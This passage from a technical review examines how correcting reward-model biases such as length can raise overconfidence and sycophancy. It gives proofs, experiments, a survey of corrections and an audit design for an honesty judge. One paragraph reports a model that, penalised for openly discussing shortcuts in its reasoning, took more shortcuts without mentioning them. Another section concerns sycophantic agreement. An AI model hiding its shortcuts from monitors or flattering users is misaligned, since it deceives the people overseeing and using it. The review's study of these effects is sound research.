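| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Confidence AUC | .71 | .72 | .71 | .65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The confidence AUC measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It fell at the strongest penalty, so the model's confidence became less informative as well as too high. Training without a penalty had almost no effect on accuracy or confidence, so the penalty is the likely cause. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

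Most of the increase in overconfidence came from the fall in accuracy. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without a penalty and by 43 at the strongest penalty. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 extra points, and higher stated confidence accounts for four. The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. At the weaker penalty, which returned answers to about their original length, the fall in accuracy was not significant.

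The experiment leaves two other gaps. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure how often the model declined to answer. They consider an increase in refusals unlikely, partly because the grader compared answers with reference answers. But such a grader would mark a refusal as wrong, so refusals could have lowered accuracy. They also measured confidence as a stated probability on trivia questions, a different construct from a confident tone. *One Bias After Another* had shown that this reward model strongly prefers plain answers to hedged ones. Counting hedges in the trained model's ordinary answers would show whether the penalty had made it hedge less.

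### How removing length can raise confidence

A small calculation shows how correcting one bias can increase another. Suppose length and confidence each have a standard deviation of 1 across the starting model's answers, and correlate at −.5 because hedging makes answers longer. The reward is length plus confidence.

In the idealised version of reinforcement learning that Shapira and colleagues used, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$. If the features are normally distributed, their averages shift by

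$$\begin{aligned}
\text{shift in length} &= \beta\,(w_L + \rho\, w_C),\\
\text{shift in confidence} &= \beta\,(w_C + \rho\, w_L),
\end{aligned}$$

where $w_L$ and $w_C$ are the weights of length and confidence and $\rho$ is their correlation. Each feature moves partly because the reward favours it and partly because the reward favours something correlated with it. With $\beta = 1$, which corresponds to a unit penalty for leaving the starting model, the results are:

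| Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | .5 | .5 |
| 0 | 1 | −.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the two biases partly cancel because longer answers tend to be less confident. Removing the reward for length ends this cancellation, so confidence rises twice as much, and answers become shorter than the starting model's because confident answers tend to be short. The reward model's weight on confidence is 1 throughout, so a test of the reward model alone would find no new bias.

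The last row shows what happens if the penalty is so strong that it turns a preference for length into a preference for brevity. This may have happened in the experiment, because the penalties were fixed amounts rather than estimates of how much the reward model favoured length.

The effect on confidence depends on the sign of its correlation with length. If longer answers were *more* confident, with a correlation of .5, removing length would lower the shift in confidence from 1.5 to 1. A developer who knows how features correlate in the starting model can therefore roughly predict which other biases a correction will increase.

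### Why audit data cannot settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on audit data can reliably distinguish removing a bias from relocating it or overcorrecting for it. Overcorrection lowers true quality without moving another bias. The result holds even if the audit includes the true quality of every response.

One example is enough for the proof. It adds accuracy as a third feature and assumes that only accuracy matters. The reward is length plus confidence plus accuracy, and the correction removes length. The example applies this reward to four starting models that differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated, and $\beta$ is 1. The table gives the effect of the correction, which is the average after training on the corrected reward minus the average after training on the original one.

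| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Effect on confidence | Effect on accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −.5 | 0 | +.5 | Bias removed |
| −.5 | −.5 | +.5 | +.5 | Accuracy improves, but confidence rises too |
| −.5 | .25 | +.5 | −.25 | Bias relocated, with a loss of accuracy |
| 0 | .5 | 0 | −.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases have the same audit data, the same two rewards and the same true quality for each audited response, so any benchmark accuracy, correlation or win rate computed from them is also the same. The outcomes differ because the starting models differ, and the audit data contain no information about those models.

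The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, so correcting for length also lowers confidence. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another bias as relocation, even a reduction. The argument works with either sign, but the table uses a negative correlation to show the case that would worry a developer, in which confidence rises.

The third row also shows that relocation need not cause the harm. Accuracy falls there because longer answers were slightly more accurate, and it would fall by the same .25 even if length and confidence were unrelated. Similarly, TriviaQA accuracy fell as confidence rose, but the experiment doesn't establish that one caused the other.

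The theorem depends on the audit data not coming from the starting model. If the data are sampled from the starting model and the developer knows $\beta$, reweighting each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ gives an estimate of what the trained model will do. This estimate is reliable only when training shifts the answers slightly. If training moves a normally distributed feature by three standard deviations, 10,000 reweighted answers give about as much information as one answer sampled directly from the trained model.

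Audit scores still have some use despite an impossibility result of this kind. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench predicted fairly well how good the resulting chat model was, with rank correlations of .75 for best-of-N sampling and .61 for reinforcement learning. Developers can use such scores to discard poor reward models, but not to conclude that a particular correction worked.

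Benchmarks that only rank responses also don't detect changes in scale. If a correction halves every score, the rankings and the accuracy stay the same, but the effect on training is the same as halving $\beta$. In the two-feature example, both shifts would fall from .5 to .25. A developer might then conclude that the correction had reduced a bias when it had only weakened training.

### What a developer would have to measure

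A developer can, however, tell the outcomes apart by comparing a model trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The developer measures how much the two models differ in true quality and in each of the other suspected biases. This result is close to true by definition, because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these differences.

The proof assumes that rewards and features are bounded, that no feature is a combination of the others, and that each feature can vary while the others stay the same. Real features satisfy the last condition only roughly. For example, a very short answer cannot contain many exclamation marks.

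In practice, the harder requirements are a trustworthy measure of true quality and a complete list of suspected biases. That list could be long. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an audit in which Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested 17 candidate attributes on the same Skywork reward model. The model rewarded ten that a stronger judge disliked, including triple spaces between words, an invented quotation from a named official and made-up supporting details. A developer who tracks only length, confidence and sycophancy would miss all of these. Comparing averages can also miss a change in which some answers become much more confident and others much less.

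Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction with best-of-N sampling or a short training run, starting from at least two models of different origin. They also recommend estimating quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward's specification, since otherwise the judge may have the same faults.

### A correction that passed its own test

The researchers also retested a published correction by Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve to the relationship between reward and length and subtracts it from the scores. Across all prompts together, it lowered the average size of the correlation between reward and length from .316 to .037. But best-of-N sampling only ever compares answers to the same prompt. The table shows the average correlation within prompts, using 64 answers to each prompt from AlpacaEval, and how often a judge preferred the answer selected with the corrected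 reward to the one selected with the original reward, after adjusting for length:

| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Corrected choice preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | .168 | .048 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −.061 | −.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | .134 | −.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | .065 | −.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | .088 | −.228 | 51.2% |

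Three reward models went from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones, and the average size of the correlation rose from .103 to .116. On grade-school math, the correction had the opposite effect and left all five reward models favouring longer answers. The accuracy of the answers AllenAI-Llama-8B selected fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Pooling prompts is the likely reason. Some prompts call for longer answers than others, and reward scores aren't comparable across prompts, so a curve fitted to all of them can subtract the wrong amount within each prompt. A developer could detect this without training a model by calculating the correlation separately for each prompt. The case therefore illustrates a badly chosen audit statistic more than the impossibility theorem.

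Even the better statistic did not predict the outcome well. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the strongest preference for short answers, yet its selected answers improved the most. The differences are small, and the adjusted win rate still depends somewhat on length. In another study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, one model's win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long its answers were asked to be.

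### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. In five, output quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. Another 12 reported better outputs but did not track the other biases. The remaining 13 did not isolate or measure the effect on output quality. None of the 30 measured whether the resulting model became more confident.

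The corrections may still have worked. Most of the works predate the standard the survey applies, and some of the 12 had good evidence of improvement. For example, human raters preferred the model Shen and colleagues trained with a length correction to one trained without it, giving it a 57.5% win rate with ties counted as half, and its answers were shorter. But human preference is a weak check on confidence in particular, because the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

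The evidence for several corrections from earlier sections has similar gaps. Papadatos and Freedman made poem feedback less sycophantic by subtracting a probe's score, but they did not report whether the selected feedback was any good. The accuracy gains from retraining reward models on edited pairs were measured on audit data.

### Shorter answers and agreement

A length penalty could also affect sycophancy, if agreeing with the user tends to take fewer words. To check, Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight chat models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average than those that didn't (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after controlling for the model and the post. One plausible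 reason is that criticism needs more explanation than approval.

The link depends on how one measures sycophancy. The models had separately given each post a one-word verdict, and these verdicts were not reliably related to the length of the longer responses (−15.0 characters, with an interval from −30.3 to 0.3). The two measures agreed on only 72.1% of responses. An AI judge labelled the endorsements, so the difference in length might partly reflect how that judge reads short responses.

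The two-feature calculation implies that removing a reward for length could increase endorsement when the two are negatively correlated. The training experiment found no significant increase in sycophancy, but it measured a different behaviour, whether the model abandoned factual answers under pressure. Beigi and colleagues' results suggest the opposite association, since the model they trained to exploit length by being verbose became slightly more sycophantic. A developer can't assume that either association holds for a new model and set of prompts.

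### When length is useful information

Longer answers are sometimes better, so a loss of accuracy may only show that the penalty removed something useful. The survey describes an experiment in which Bu and colleagues balanced the training data so that length no longer predicted preference. The resulting model's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the starting model. GPT-4o preferred them to an uncorrected model's answers in 25% of comparisons and preferred the uncorrected model's in 45%. Bu and colleagues' own method, which lets the value of length depend on the prompt, won 37% of comparisons with the uncorrected model and lost 28%. Its answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the uncorrected model.

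Lamparth and colleagues propose testing for this by trying weaker corrections. If one of them improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing useful information. In their experiment, neither of the two penalty strengths raised TriviaQA accuracy, but two are too few for a proper test. TriviaQA also measures only one part of quality, and the experiment did not test whether people found the shorter answers more helpful.

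### Larger models and a penalty on written reasoning

The experiment used one small chat model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Work by Miao and colleagues, discussed in *Reward Bias Substitution*, provides some supporting evidence. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with the same kind of length penalty, and output quality still declined late in training. They attributed the decline to excessively cautious refusals, citing examples rather than a measured increase over training without the penalty.

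*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related case at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during a training run. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

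The Google penalty fell on a sign of the unwanted behaviour, while the length experiment penalised its target directly. But the measurement problem is similar. A developer who counted only openly discussed shortcuts would have seen a large improvement, and finding the unmentioned ones required checking what the model had done.

### Judges that only grade

If nobody uses a judge's scores to change the models it grades, correcting those scores for length can't make any model more confident. Only the graded responses matter in that case, so an audit of similar responses is a fair test.

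However, developers often use such grades to choose between versions of a model, which is a mild form of optimisation. Suppose that ten versions differ in average length and confidence, that both features are normally distributed, and that their correlation is again −.5. If the judge rewards both features equally, the winning version will on average be .77 standard deviations above the mean in confidence. If the developer corrects the judge for length, this doubles to 1.54. Versions of one model usually differ much less than individual answers do, so the practical effect may be small, but it grows with the number of versions the developer compares.

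## A complete test for an honesty judge, worked through

Suppose a company prompts a language model to grade the honesty of chatbot answers from 0 to 4 and wants to train a chatbot on the grades. A high grade might reflect honesty, but it might also reflect agreement with the user, fluent writing, length or a confident tone. An auditor can combine the methods from the earlier studies into one test that rules out these other explanations step by step.

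### Defining honesty in parts

An honest speaker says what they believe, but a judge that sees only text can't observe beliefs. An auditor can partly avoid this problem by putting the relevant facts in the prompt. For example, a user pastes in a laptop warranty and asks whether it covers water damage. A chatbot that contradicts the warranty has misreported information it had. But it may have misread the text, so the audit measures accurate reporting of a known source, which is narrower than honesty.

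For dividing a construct into parts, a good model is grain calibration, which Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, proposed for language models that classify texts. It splits a construct into yes-or-no questions, called clauses, that a model can answer from the text. The model quotes the passage that supports each answer, and an explicit rule combines the answers. For the warranty question, the clauses might be:

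- Detection: does the answer state whether the warranty covers water damage?
- Accuracy: does that statement match the warranty?
- Completeness: does the answer include every condition that would change the conclusion?
- Distinction: does the answer match what the user expected?

An answer counts as honest if the first three replies are "yes". The distinction clause is not part of this rule, and the auditor uses it only to check whether agreement affects the judge's grade. An evasive answer fails the detection clause, so it gets no honesty grade rather than a low one.

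Pita proposes fitting the rule's weights to human labels and then comparing them with the theory, but presents no new data. For honesty, it is safer to fix the rule in advance, because fitting it to human labels could build the annotators' mistakes into it. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

Pita applied the method with a fixed rule in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026). Three models labelled 748 Portuguese texts for the moral theme of authority, once with the whole definition in a single prompt and once clause by clause. The table shows their F1 scores against human labels (F1 combines the share of positive labels that are right with the share of true cases found). The recovery gap is the difference between a model's two scores.

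| Model | Whole definition | Separate clauses | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA, 9 billion parameters | .711 | .359 | .352 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | .770 | .649 | .121 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | .753 | .725 | .028 |

Pita concludes that only about half of AMALIA's performance can be attributed to the theory, and that the rest probably comes from shortcuts such as general moral outrage. But a model that is bad at answering the clauses would also have a large gap. On the 448 texts reserved for the main test, AMALIA found a reference to authority or social order in only 17.9%, although about half were candidates for a positive label. A small gap wouldn't prove validity either because, as Pita acknowledges, it shows only that the model can reach the right labels through the clauses, not that it does so when it sees the whole definition.

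The auditor can regress the honesty judge's overall grade on the clause answers. If the distinction clause has a clear weight after controlling for the other clauses, the judge is probably grading agreement too.

### Crossing correctness with agreement

The auditor writes a correct and a wrong answer to the warranty question, along with two versions of the user's message. In one version, the user expects the warranty to cover water damage, and in the other, the user expects it not to. Each answer appears with each message, which gives four combinations. The grades are invented:

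| | Agrees with the user | Disagrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Wrong | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Correctness is worth 1.4 points in both columns, and agreement is worth 1.2 points in both rows. There is no interaction, because neither effect depends on the other. The average grade is 1.7, so the total squared variation between cells is

$$1.3^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 + 1.3^2 = 3.40.$$

Agreement moves each cell .6 above or below the average, which accounts for 4 × .6² = 1.44, or 42% of the total. Correctness accounts for the other 58%.

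The answers are worded identically in both columns, so length, fluency and tone can't explain the 1.2 points. The warranty should cover the damage in half of the audit's questions, so that a preference for good news doesn't look like a response to correctness.

An ordinary accuracy test would miss the problem, because the correct answer always gets the higher grade. Its margin is 2.6 points when the user is right (3.0 to 0.4) but only 0.2 when the user is wrong (1.8 to 1.6). If the margin varied between questions with a standard deviation of 1, the judge would grade the correct answer higher more than 99% of the time when the user was right, but only 58% of the time when the user was wrong.

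It also matters that each cell has the same number of cases. Suppose that half of the answers in an ordinary sample are correct and that users are right 80% of the time. Correct answers would then average 2.76 and wrong ones 0.64, so correctness would seem to add 2.12 points, but 0.72 of that would come from agreement.

The 42% would change with how serious the errors are and how firmly the user states a belief, so the auditor should also report the two effects in points.

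A reward model trained on pairs needs a slightly different calculation, because its scores aren't comparable across prompts and changing the user's message changes the prompt. The auditor can still use the differences within each prompt. If $C$ is the effect of correctness and $A$ the effect of agreement, then

$$C + A = 3.0 - 0.4 = 2.6, \qquad C - A = 1.8 - 1.6 = 0.2,$$

which again gives $C = 1.4$ and $A = 1.2$. An interaction, however, would look exactly like an arbitrary difference between the two prompts. The audit can therefore test for one in a judge with a fixed grading scale but not in this kind of reward model.

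### Adding length, tone and fluency

The other rivals need their own edits:

| Attribute | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The answer alone | The answer with neutral filler |
| Tone | "The warranty excludes water damage." | "There is absolutely no doubt that the warranty excludes water damage." |
| Fluency | Smooth sentences | Clumsy but clear sentences |

With correctness and agreement, this makes five factors and 32 combinations per question. The auditor can halve that number by coding the two levels of each factor as +1 and −1 and keeping only the combinations whose five codes multiply to +1. These 16 are enough to estimate all five effects and every interaction between two factors, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

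Length and fluency should not affect the honesty grade. An emphatic false statement is arguably more dishonest than a plain one, so an emphatic tone may lower the grade of a wrong answer, but it should never raise a grade.

The test covers both sensitivity and invariance, which *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measured in the seven judges of scientific claims.

All of this depends on the edits changing only what they should. If a language model writes them, rewriting every version twice, as in RATE, cancels some of its incidental corrections. Pita's Portuguese study, which translated its texts from English, has a good procedure for checking for other unintended changes. A second model checked each translation on five criteria, translations that failed were redone, and a person decided the remaining cases. Pita then compared 120 translations with the originals and found two errors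 that the automatic check had missed. That is an error rate of 1.7%, but with so few translations the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

The auditor then runs a manipulation check on the edited answers, in which each person rates only one attribute. The auditor should decide beforehand how much change is too much in an attribute the edit wasn't meant to affect, because a small check can easily miss a real difference. Discarding failed edits may leave only the obvious ones, so the auditor should report how many were discarded.

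### Methods that do not share errors

The crossed design shows what affects this judge's grade. To find out whether the grade measures the same thing as other measures of honesty, the auditor needs methods that are unlikely to share the same errors.

Agreement between people and models is not enough to validate a judge, because both can make the same mistake. Pita's proposal describes a study in which Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT and human raters estimate romantic attraction from speed-dating transcripts. Their ratings correlated at .21 to .35 with each other but only about .12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both treated negation as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations.

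Checkable answers provide a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) describes expert-created reference answers as the strongest form of validation, and found that only 13 of 49 studies had tested their judges for any bias. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) works clause by clause, checking a judge's yes-or-no replies against known answers. Its 49 cases cover five criteria, or about ten each, which is enough to expose a judge that calls every response compliant but not to measure accuracy precisely. If a judge gets nine out of ten cases right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

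To limit halo, each human rater scores only one attribute, and the judge scores each attribute in a separate call. A judge from a different model family may have different biases, but the auditor should check this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes the correlation between judges' errors as one of its measures of reliability. If $k$ judges' errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlate at $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

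$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Averaging three judges with independent errors would remove 67% of the error variance. If their errors correlated at .6, averaging would remove only 27%, and adding more judges could never raise that above 40%.

### Analysing the matrix

The auditor now has scores for honesty, agreement, fluency and tone from human raters, the audited judge and a second judge. A multitrait-multimethod matrix of these scores is easier to interpret than usual because the design made the attributes independent. If the audited judge's honesty and agreement scores correlate at .60 across these answers, the correlation must come from overlapping definitions or from the judge, since honest answers in this set are no more likely to agree with the user than dishonest ones.

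The classic statistical model for such a matrix has correlated traits and correlated methods. It treats the score for trait $t$ by method $m$ as

$$x_{tm} = \lambda_{tm}T_t + \gamma_{tm}M_m + \varepsilon_{tm},$$

where $T_t$ is the trait, $M_m$ is whatever the method adds to all its scores, and $\varepsilon_{tm}$ is error. The loadings $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ would then show how much of the honesty score comes from honesty and how much from the judge's general habits.

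In practice, the model often can't be estimated. Marsh and colleagues report that the calculation frequently fails to converge or gives impossible results such as negative variances, even with simulated data that fit the model perfectly. Simpler versions behave better, but each gives something up:

- Uncorrelated methods: this version assumes that different methods have nothing in common, which is doubtful for two judges with similar training data.
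- One method fewer: dropping the method factor for the human raters makes them the reference, so any bias they share becomes part of the trait.
- Correlated errors: this version replaces the method factors with correlations between the leftover errors of scores from the same method, so it no longer describes each method's influence as a single variable.

All these models also assume that trait and method effects add up. Marsh and colleagues warn that the models can't detect when a method works well for some traits and badly for others. A judge that separates honesty from fluency but not from agreement might be such a case.

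Marsh and colleagues recommend a simpler analysis that returns to Campbell and Fiske's criteria. The auditor measures each combination of trait and method in at least three ways and fits a model with one unobserved variable per combination and no method factors. The model estimates the correlations between these variables after removing random error. The auditor then tests each criterion as a difference between correlations, with a standard error.

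The three honesty measures should be different clauses, because three paraphrases of one question might all reflect the same misreading. An overall grade alone can't support this analysis.

Marsh and colleagues demonstrated it on 18,047 students, using school subjects in place of methods. Correlations for the same trait in different subjects averaged .43, which was .28 higher than for different traits in different subjects but only .04 higher than for different traits in the same subject. With so many students, even a difference of .04 was clearly distinguishable from zero, so the auditor should also consider whether a difference is large enough to matter.

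Fixed cut-offs, such as .85 for the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, are only conventions. A ratio of .88 between helpfulness and correctness might be accurate in ordinary chat data, but .60 between honesty and agreement would be a serious failure in this audit, because the two are independent by design. An estimate of .82 with an interval from .74 to .90 is also inconclusive, since the interval includes .85. Pita set limits for the recovery gap before the main test (below .05 is closed, .10 or more is open). This prevents choosing limits to suit the results, but the values are still arbitrary.

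### Separating prompts, judges and repeats

The judge's grade may also change with the wording of its instructions or from one run to the next. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides the variation in scores among such sources. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the theory with simulated grades for 120 emails in which English learners ask a professor for more time. In the simulation, three models grade every email five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions.

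| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between emails | 1.089 |
| Wordings rank emails differently | .052 |
| Models rank emails differently | .154 |
| Rankings depend on the combination of wording and model | .072 |
| Repeated runs and remaining error | .108 |

(Differences in overall severity don't affect rankings, so the table leaves them out. They matter when grades have a pass mark.)

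Let $\sigma^2_p$ be the variance between emails and let the other terms follow the order of the table. With $n_q$ wordings, $n_m$ models and $n_r$ runs, the generalizability coefficient is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pq}}{n_q} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pqm}}{n_q n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{r}}{n_q n_m n_r}}.$$

The coefficient for one wording, one model and one run is 1.089/1.475 = .74. Repeated runs of the same model and wording agree at about .93, but only because they repeat the quirks of that model and wording. Five such runs raise the coefficient only to .78, while four calls spread over two wordings and two models raise it to .88.

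The right coefficient depends on what the developer wants to claim. The company plans to use one particular judge, so that judge's disagreements with other models aren't random error. If Kishore's figures applied, counting only wording and repetition as error would give 1.243/1.475 = .84. But this higher coefficient measures how consistently the judge applies its own view of honesty, and that view could be wrong.

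Kishore also built a preference for length into the simulated models. Their average grade still correlated at .88 with the human average and passed every conventional test of agreement. The bias even increased $\sigma^2_p$, because longer emails consistently got higher grades, so a generalizability study can't replace the crossed test. Kishore found the bias only by regressing the difference between model and human grades on length, which showed that the models gave an extra .23 points per standard deviation of length.

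Real judges can have a very different pattern of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed three judges' verdicts on 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance and disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%, while the wording of the prompt alone accounted for less than 0.5%. These shares describe uncertainty in the benchmark's average, where noise in single verdicts mostly cancels out, so they would be a poor guide for training, which uses individual grades. Messing recommends a small pilot with the prompts and judges the developer might use.

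The auditor should also study variation in the *effects*. If agreement adds 1.2 points on average but ranges from 0.3 to 2.1 depending on the instructions, a better prompt might remove most of the problem.

### How many questions to test

Marsh and colleagues suggest more than 200 cases for their analysis. In this audit, each case should be a different question. Sixteen versions of one warranty answer share the same facts and much of the same wording, so counting them as 16 independent cases would make the results look more precise than they are.

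The crossed test needs a similar number. Suppose the effect of agreement varies between questions with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With $n$ questions, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Fifty questions give a margin of about .42 points, and 216 give .20. Extra runs on the same 50 questions would reduce noise but wouldn't show whether the effect is the same for questions about medicine or law.

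### What to report

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) proposes 45 questions for documenting a judge, grouped into five cards covering context, criteria, prototyping, the final set-up and its evaluation. Some cover information that published work often omits, such as the exact model version, every prompt the team tried and when the team stopped making changes. The prompt history matters because a team that tries 30 prompts and reports the best one may just have been lucky. The paper doesn't test whether the cards lead to better judges, and a developer could answer the question about validity with only a correlation with human ratings.

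Norman and colleagues warn that reporting only Cohen's kappa, without checks for consistency and position bias, can give a false sense of reliability. They also limit their results to March and April 2026, since companies can change a hosted model. Kishore's checklist also includes every variance component with its interval, the share of unusable outputs and the results of each bias test.

The most useful addition to the honesty judge's report would be the four cell averages, with intervals for the effects of correctness and agreement. Readers could then see that the judge always preferred the correct answer, but that this preference almost disappeared when the user was wrong. The report should also include the definition of honesty, the checks on the edits and the full matrix. How good a judge needs to be depends on its use, as Chehbouni and colleagues point out. A judge that selects answers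 for human review can have faults that would be unacceptable in a training reward.

### Using the score to select and train

Whether training makes a chatbot more sycophantic depends on the difference between the effects of correctness and agreement on the grade, not on the share of variation due to agreement. When the user is wrong, a correct answer gets 1.8 and an agreeable one gets 1.6. Suppose the chatbot agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time. In the idealised version of reinforcement learning from the earlier sections, with $\beta = 1$, training with these grades would lower that to 17%. A judge with the same response to correctness and none to agreement would lower it to 6%. If agreement added 1.5 points to the original judge's grade instead of 1.2, training would raise the rate to 22%.

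Real answers vary in many other ways, and audit data can't show how a particular chatbot will change, so the last step is to use the judge on new answers from at least two chatbots of different origin. For each new question, the auditor samples 64 answers and compares the one the judge scores highest with one chosen at random. The questions should come from a mix of users who are right, who are wrong and who express no belief. A short training run can then reveal changes that selecting from existing answers can't produce.

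Someone other than the audited judge has to assess the results. In work cited by Chehbouni and colleagues, Lee and colleagues trained a model on a judge's feedback and had people rate its answers. The auditor should also check the facts against the source documents and count refusals. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) calls for separate evidence that a judge is useful for its target task, after a study in which the judges passed other checks but failed the one for usefulness. If the selected answers are more agreeable or emphatic but no more accurate, the company shouldn't train on the honesty grade, even if the judge did well on the crossed test.
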